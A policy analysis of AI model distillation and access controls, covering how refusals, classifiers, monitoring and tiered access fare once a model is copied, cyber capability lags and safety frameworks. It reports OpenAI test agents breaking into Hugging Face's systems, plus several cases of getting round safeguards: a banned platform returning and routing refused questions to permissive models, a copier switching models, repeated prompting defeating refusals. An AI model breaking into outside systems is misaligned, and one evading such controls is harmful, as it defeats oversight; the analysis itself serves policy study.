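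Developers can cooperate without a new law. OpenAI shares signs of attack with other providers. The US agencies want model developers, cloud companies and services that resell access to compare their records, because the Chinese companies deliberately spread their requests among them. Evidence from a second company can provide the independent check that a doubtful flag needs. But if companies share flags without the evidence, a customer wrongly suspected by one company could lose access to all of them. The main providers are also competitors, so an agreement about whom to exclude could raise questions under competition law.

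The US government can take stronger measures. The Commerce Department can put a company on its Entity List, which requires suppliers to get a licence before sending it American goods and technology, including advanced chips. The Treasury can impose financial sanctions, which freeze a company's assets in the United States and forbid Americans to do business with it. These measures don't require proof in court of a breach of contract, and they can hurt a company even if it no longer has any American accounts.

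Zhipu's case suggests that adding a company to the Entity List does not by itself stop extraction. The Commerce Department listed Zhipu in January 2025, and Anthropic's allegations against it concern the summer of 2026. The listing may still have slowed the company by making chips harder to get. It could also have made copying more attractive, since answers from a stronger model can replace some of the computation a company lacks the chips for. Financial sanctions would put more pressure on companies that want foreign customers and investors, but would also affect people abroad who use those companies' models for ordinary work.

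Penalties would be more effective with China's help, but Beijing defends distillation itself as a neutral technique. Fraud and misuse of personal data may be easier to agree on. China's privacy law generally requires a person's separate consent before a company sends their data abroad, and Anthropic says Moonshot forwarded surveillance records from Chengdu to an American company.

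## What controlled access still protects

The controls on a model still work after it has been copied. Anthropic can still refuse, monitor or ban people who use Claude, even if another company has trained a model on Claude's answers. But those controls are much less useful once the people they stop can do the same thing with a copy.

### Control by control

The owner of a copy can keep the weights private and sell access, or publish them. The table lists these cases separately because publishing the weights removes options that even a careless owner would otherwise keep.

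| Control | What it does for the original | Copy sold as a service | Copy with open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Makes the model itself decline harmful requests | The copy has whatever refusals its own training left or added | Users start with the same refusals but can train them away |
| Classifiers | Block dangerous requests and answers that the model might let through | The copy's owner must supply its own | Each user decides whether to run any |
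| Monitoring and bans | Link suspicious requests and close accounts | Only the copy's owner or host can see the requests and act | Nobody can watch private use, and there is no account to close |
| Regional limits | Keep out customers in countries the developer doesn't serve | The copy's owner chooses its own markets | Anyone who finds a download can use it |
| Tiered access | Reserves the riskiest functions for vetted users | The owner may set tiers of its own for whatever the copy has learned | Every user gets everything the copy can do |
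| Correction and withdrawal | Lets the developer repair a safeguard or retire the model | Only the copy's owner can do this | The owner can publish a safer version, but old downloads still work |

The losses in the last column are permanent, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK's AI Security Institute. A model can still refuse requests after its weights are published, but refusals hardly hindered the institute's tests of recent open-weight models. DeepSeek's V4-Pro sometimes declined a task, but it complied after a few repeat attempts.

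Tiered access is the control most likely to still work in part after a model is copied. Bans and monitoring work only while someone is using the service, but tiers determine which answers leave the company. If ordinary customers never receive a working attack program, resellers have none to pass on. The protection is incomplete because a student model can learn part of a restricted skill from permitted answers, as the chemistry experiment showed.

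Anthropic's September report describes how determined users of Claude itself respond to these controls. In May 2026, its biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could have made a mosquito-borne virus more dangerous. The request led investigators to a platform that gave dozens of life-science researchers access to Claude from regions Anthropic doesn't serve. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days. The platform's developer also began using more permissive models for questions that Claude would refuse, and wrote an automated check that failed if such a question reached Claude.

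In another of Anthropic's cases, a bird flu researcher in an unsupported region used only Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, because the classifiers on stronger models block such work. Anthropic estimates that these weaker models gave mostly clerical help with data analysis and study design. Anthropic is judging its own product, but the case is reasonable evidence that a restriction helps when the user has no better model available. A capable copy without classifiers would have given the researcher an alternative.

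Two further cases concerned toxins that could become either medicines or weapons. The classifier let most of this work through because Anthropic designed it to keep novices from making known weapons. Although Anthropic sells access to the general public, it concludes that the only safe way to offer frontier biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users.

### Zhipu's change of target

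Zhipu's attempt to copy cybersecurity skills is the best-documented case of a safeguard changing what a copier did. Before Zhipu released GLM 5.3, its researchers turned public collections of software flaws into capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately flawed system to find hidden text. They then needed a strong model to solve the challenges. By Anthropic's account, Fable's safeguards spoiled the results, so the researchers switched to another US company's model and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly as the grader.

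The safeguards protected Fable. They protected others only to the extent that Zhipu learned less from the rival's model it used instead. If that model solved the challenges about as well as Fable would have, Zhipu lost little more than time. If Fable would have solved many more, the safeguards kept some of its skill out of GLM 5.3. Anthropic does not compare the two models or estimate what Zhipu gained.

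A skill is therefore only as well protected as the least guarded model that is good enough to teach it. One company's heavy spending on safeguards may mainly push copiers to a competitor's model, or to one of its own older models, such as Anthropic's Opus 4.6. To stop copiers from using its older models, a developer would have to add the newer safeguards to them or withdraw them, which would inconvenience customers who have built software around them. Stopping copiers from switching to a competitor would take a shared minimum standard of safeguards for models of similar ability.

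The virology platform's users also went to whichever model was permissive enough, although they wanted answers rather than training data. A new copy with weak safeguards would therefore matter most if it were also better than the permissive models people can already use.

### No observed attempts on Mythos

Anthropic also says it has not observed distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, neither of which is open to the public. This is what one would expect if restricting access worked, because the usual method of copying uses thousands of fraudulent accounts, and ordinary accounts can't reach these models. But a serious attempt would more likely use a login stolen from a vetted organisation, a dishonest employee there, or saved conversations. The first two could look like the organisation's normal work, and the third might leave no trace on Anthropic's servers.

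If Anthropic had a 50% chance of noticing each attempt, independently of the others, it would miss a single attempt half the time but miss all of five attempts only about 3% of the time (0.5⁵). So the fact that Anthropic saw none is fairly good evidence against frequent attempts but poor evidence against a single one. A single leak could matter, because 5,000 answers were enough to teach measurable skill in the chemistry experiment.

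The restriction probably still deserves some credit for the absence of attempts on a more capable model. Zhipu wanted Fable's cyber skills badly enough to try to get them, so a lack of access is a more plausible explanation than a lack of interest.

### The cyber lag and the time it gives defenders

Even an imperfect restriction provides what AISI calls preparation time, when defenders who have the most capable closed models can act before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards.

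AISI estimated the window by comparing two open-weight models, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with older closed ones. On 70 short cybersecurity tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were released four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. AISI also tested the models on a simulated corporate network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier.

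AISI summarises these results as a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. V4-Pro's lag on long attacks was probably more than seven months, because on the simulated network it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and already behind the best models in cybersecurity. AISI puts less weight on the network results because they come from a small number of simulations. The simulations also had no active defenders, and AISI did not try to get the best possible performance out of the open-weight models. The estimate of 4 to 7 months also does not predict how soon open-weight models will match the unusually large gains that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

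Measuring a model's lag in months also leaves out price. On tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost $0.28, at the developers' advertised prices. An attacker who could use either model would get about 45 attempts from V4-Pro for the price of one from Opus 4.5, which could partly make up for V4-Pro's lower ability.

How large a difference in ability the lag represents depends on how fast the best models improve. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports AISI's February 2026 estimate that their cyber time horizon doubled every 4.7 months. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, that a model completes with a given reliability, here 80%. If that pace holds, a lag of *L* months means the leading models can handle tasks

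2^(*L*/4.7)

times as long as the followers can. This comes to 1.8 times for a lag of four months and 2.8 times for seven. In November 2025, AISI had put the doubling time at eight months, which would make a seven-month lag worth only 1.8 times. A shorter lag can therefore coexist with an undiminished gap in ability if the leaders are speeding up.

### What extraction takes from the window

Suppose open-weight models would take eight months to match a new cyber capability without extraction, but only five with it. Defenders would lose three of their eight months, or 37.5%, but the loss of protection could be larger. If organisations repaired vulnerable systems at a steady rate and needed ten months to finish, 20% of the systems would still be exposed after eight months and 50% after five. If they needed only four months, all the systems would be repaired before open-weight models matched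 the capability, even with extraction.

These numbers are invented, because nobody has measured how much distillation shortens the lead. US agencies accuse both Zhipu and DeepSeek of distilling American models, so AISI's estimate of 4 to 7 months already includes anything they gained that way. We therefore can't use it to work out how much longer the lead would be without distillation.

The same example can show what a delay before general release would achieve. Let *r* be the number of months before any company puts a model with the capability on general sale, *c* the time a copier then needs, and *I* the time a rival would need without copying. The capability becomes available without the original's safeguards after

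*W* = min(*I*, *r* + *c*)

months. With *I* = 8 and *c* = 5, the results are as follows.

| First general release | Copy ready | Rival ready without copying | Defenders' window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | Month 5 | Month 8 | 5 months |
| After 1 month | Month 6 | Month 8 | 6 months |
| After 3 months | Month 8 | Month 8 | 8 months |
| After 6 months | Month 11 | Month 8 | 8 months |

Three months of restricted access would recover all the lost time, and a longer delay would add nothing because the rival would reach the same capability by then anyway. But *r* depends on whichever company sells first. If a competitor offered an equally capable model after one month, the window would be six months however long the first developer waited. The calculation also assumes that trusted defenders can use the model from the start, that none of the answers they receive leak, and that the copier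 or rival releases its model as soon as it is ready.

### From internal use to open weights

If a developer keeps a model in-house, copiers have no answers to collect. OpenAI came close to doing this with GPT-6.1 Astra, which it held back to have more time to meet its safety standards, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Holding a model back means that outside defenders can't use it and outside researchers can't examine it. It also does not remove the risk of theft or of accidents inside the company. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI has since disconnected its training systems from the live internet.

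GPT-6 Astra's most dangerous functions are an example of release to a vetted group. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that the model might reach the Critical cybersecurity threshold in the company's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), the version OpenAI then released broadly can review code for security problems and write patches, but refuses more advanced requests, such as building a program to prove that a flaw is exploitable. OpenAI gave fuller access to a small group of testers first and planned to extend it through Daybreak, its programme for defensive work.

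Members of Daybreak must prove their identity, accept monitoring and restrictions on use, and make legal declarations about their work, The Next Web reports. Since September, every individual account has also needed a physical security key, which makes a stolen password much less useful. These conditions make bulk copying harder and leave few suspects if restricted answers turn up elsewhere. But vetted users receive the answers that would be most useful for training an offensive model, so one dishonest participant could do more damage than many ordinary accounts.

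Limiting access to a small group also leaves out most of the people who need to defend themselves. Security Boulevard's *OpenAI Readies Rollout of New Cyber Model as Industry Shifts to Defense* (2026) describes the first users of Mythos Preview as a handpicked set of technology and security firms. These firms can protect many others by fixing widely used software, but they won't necessarily fix the unusual system that a local hospital relies on.

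General release with safeguards reaches far more people and lets the developer learn from real use and respond to misuse. It also lets copiers collect answers at the scale of the campaigns Anthropic has reported. A developer can combine general release with vetted access, as OpenAI did with Astra, or start with a vetted group and widen access as defenders catch up.

If a model's weights are open, anyone can copy it directly instead of extracting it through its answers. AISI lists real benefits of open weights: users can run the model without sending data to anyone, adapt it to their own work, and rely on it staying the same. Some safety research is possible only with the weights. Before publishing them, a developer can train the model to be as dangerous as possible and test it, as OpenAI did for its gpt-oss models in biology and cybersecurity. The developer can then estimate what a malicious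 user could do after release, when the developer can no longer stop it.

### Extraction and the companies' safety frameworks

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have each published a framework that ties stronger protections to more dangerous capabilities. In the 2025 versions, Anthropic's and Google's security requirements focused on theft of the weights, while separate requirements covered misuse through the service. Extraction doesn't fit neatly into either category, because it involves no theft of the weights and may not involve any harmful answers. The companies revise these frameworks often, so current versions may treat extraction differently.

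OpenAI has begun to treat extraction as a safety problem in practice. It says its updated safeguards against distillation "align more closely" with those it uses for biology and cybersecurity. That statement describes its defences and doesn't commit it to holding back a model that is too easy to copy. The Next Web notes that OpenAI's framework covers what a model can do, not who gets access to it.

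The omission would matter because these frameworks start from the developer's own model. A developer could meet every requirement for guarding its weights while the answers it allowed its model to give helped another company's model cross the same danger threshold. OpenAI's 2025 framework also let the company adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, so an open-weight copy of an OpenAI model could become a reason to loosen the controls on the original.

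A framework could account for extraction by requiring a test before general release. The developer would train an open-weight model on answers that ordinary customers could obtain, then check whether the training pushed it over a capability threshold. If it did, the developer would have to treat selling those answers as a way of spreading the capability. The chemistry experiment and OpenAI's study of reasoning traces already contain much of what such a test would need. It would be difficult to choose a realistic number of answers and enough further training, and a test with too little of either would make almost any model look safe.

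### The case for tighter access

A developer can widen access to a model later, but it can't take back answers or weights that have already spread. That makes caution more attractive when nobody knows how dangerous a new capability is. In a July 2026 Anthropic statement, chief executive Dario Amodei proposed keeping advanced chips from China, cracking down on industrial-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models. He rejected a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good.

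Amodei's main worry is an authoritarian government having the most powerful AI. Whether a copied model has open weights makes little difference to that risk, since a government could train a model in secret and give it only to its military. In his view, distillation lets Chinese companies partly evade chip controls and come within a few months of the leading US models. Limits on distillation and chip controls would therefore support each other. Stopping distillation alone would still leave China other routes, since CNAS reports that it also relies on smuggled chips and remote access to foreign hardware.

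His second worry is misuse, and he uses biology to dispute the idea that wide access naturally helps defenders. He argues that a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while even a very fast vaccine programme takes years. If so, a few extra months would not be nearly enough, and restricting one company's model would achieve little unless other developers did the same. Anthropic accepts this point in its statement, which says that testing would have to be global and include China to be effective. Amodei thinks limited cooperation is possible because biological weapons threaten China too.

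Controls on open-weight models also have to apply before publication or target something users still need afterwards. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still help after developers lose control of the weights, but only if they target the right chokepoints.

### Accepting the spread and strengthening defences

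If a dangerous capability will be widely available within months, it may make more sense to spend money on withstanding it. Repairing a flaw protects against attackers whether they use a copied, stolen or independently developed model, while controlled access protects only against people who depend on the controlled model. Repairs would also be useful if extraction turned out to contribute very little.

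Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that more than 270 companies and organisations had signed by 3 August, supports giving defenders open models. It admits that nobody can control weights after release, but argues that defenders facing attackers with advanced AI need models of comparable ability, and that more teams will find more flaws if they can examine and adapt the models. The letter also objects to relying on a few closed models, which can fail in ways outsiders can't see. It calls for targeted measures against unlawful extraction rather than broad restrictions on distillation.

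Vetted access can also give defenders comparable models, so the argument is most convincing for those whom no programme is likely to admit, such as volunteers who maintain free software or small organisations in countries the developer doesn't serve. It also works better in cybersecurity than in biology, because a defender can sometimes install a software fix within hours. But even in cybersecurity, organisations need time to make fixes, and restricting the newest models is one way to give them that time. Someone who expects every capability to spread can therefore still want to delay the most dangerous ones.

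Thorbecke (2026), in *US panic is missing the point on Chinese AI*, doubts that a few American companies can contain knowledge when so many people have reasons to learn from it. She notes that resellers supply Claude to China despite Anthropic's ban, and that Anthropic, after privacy complaints, withdrew hidden code that tracked Claude Code users' locations. These examples are good evidence that people get around regional limits and that enforcing those limits burdens honest customers. They are weaker evidence about small vetted groups, where a reseller can't simply open another account.

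### Security claims and market power

Companies that sell closed models stand to gain from restrictions on open ones. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that critics, including the Trump administration adviser David Sacks, see a risk of regulatory capture, in which rules meant for safety protect the largest companies from competition. According to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*, the New York Times found that Anthropic and OpenAI were privately lobbying to restrict Chinese open models while facing price pressure from them. Amodei says Anthropic has never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and OpenAI signed the open letter defending them.

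Rules could also hurt people not involved in the alleged copying. Interconnects warns that even without an outright ban on open models, legal uncertainty and difficult paperwork could drive out small contributors. Western academics and small companies depend heavily on Chinese open-weight models, and the article estimates that building widely used replacements would take more than six months. Chinese companies would probably continue distilling in the meantime.

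A government can also cut off controlled access. Thorbecke recalls that Washington abruptly barred all foreign nationals, including some of Anthropic's own staff, from the company's top models, then reversed the decision soon afterwards. For a hospital or government elsewhere, such a decision could be as disruptive as a cyberattack. Hindustan Times' *Don't close the doors on open-weight AI* argues for open models partly because they prevent one government from switching off another country's capability overnight. It also argues that Amodei's remedies favour whoever already owns the computing power.

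The companies' commercial interest is a good reason to distrust their estimates of danger, but it doesn't mean there is no danger. AISI, which has no model to sell, also found that open weights permanently remove important safeguards. The letter's supporters have interests too. The Decoder notes that Microsoft and Google earn money by hosting open models, and Hindustan Times notes that Nvidia benefits when many small builders buy chips.

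The strength of the objection depends largely on where the rules begin to apply and who decides that a model is dangerous. Amodei supports exempting less capable models, including those from start-ups and universities, which would partly address the objection. An independent tester with published thresholds would address more of it, especially if the same thresholds applied to closed models and to the answers their developers sell. Large companies could still afford the tests more easily than a small competitor whose model came close to a threshold.
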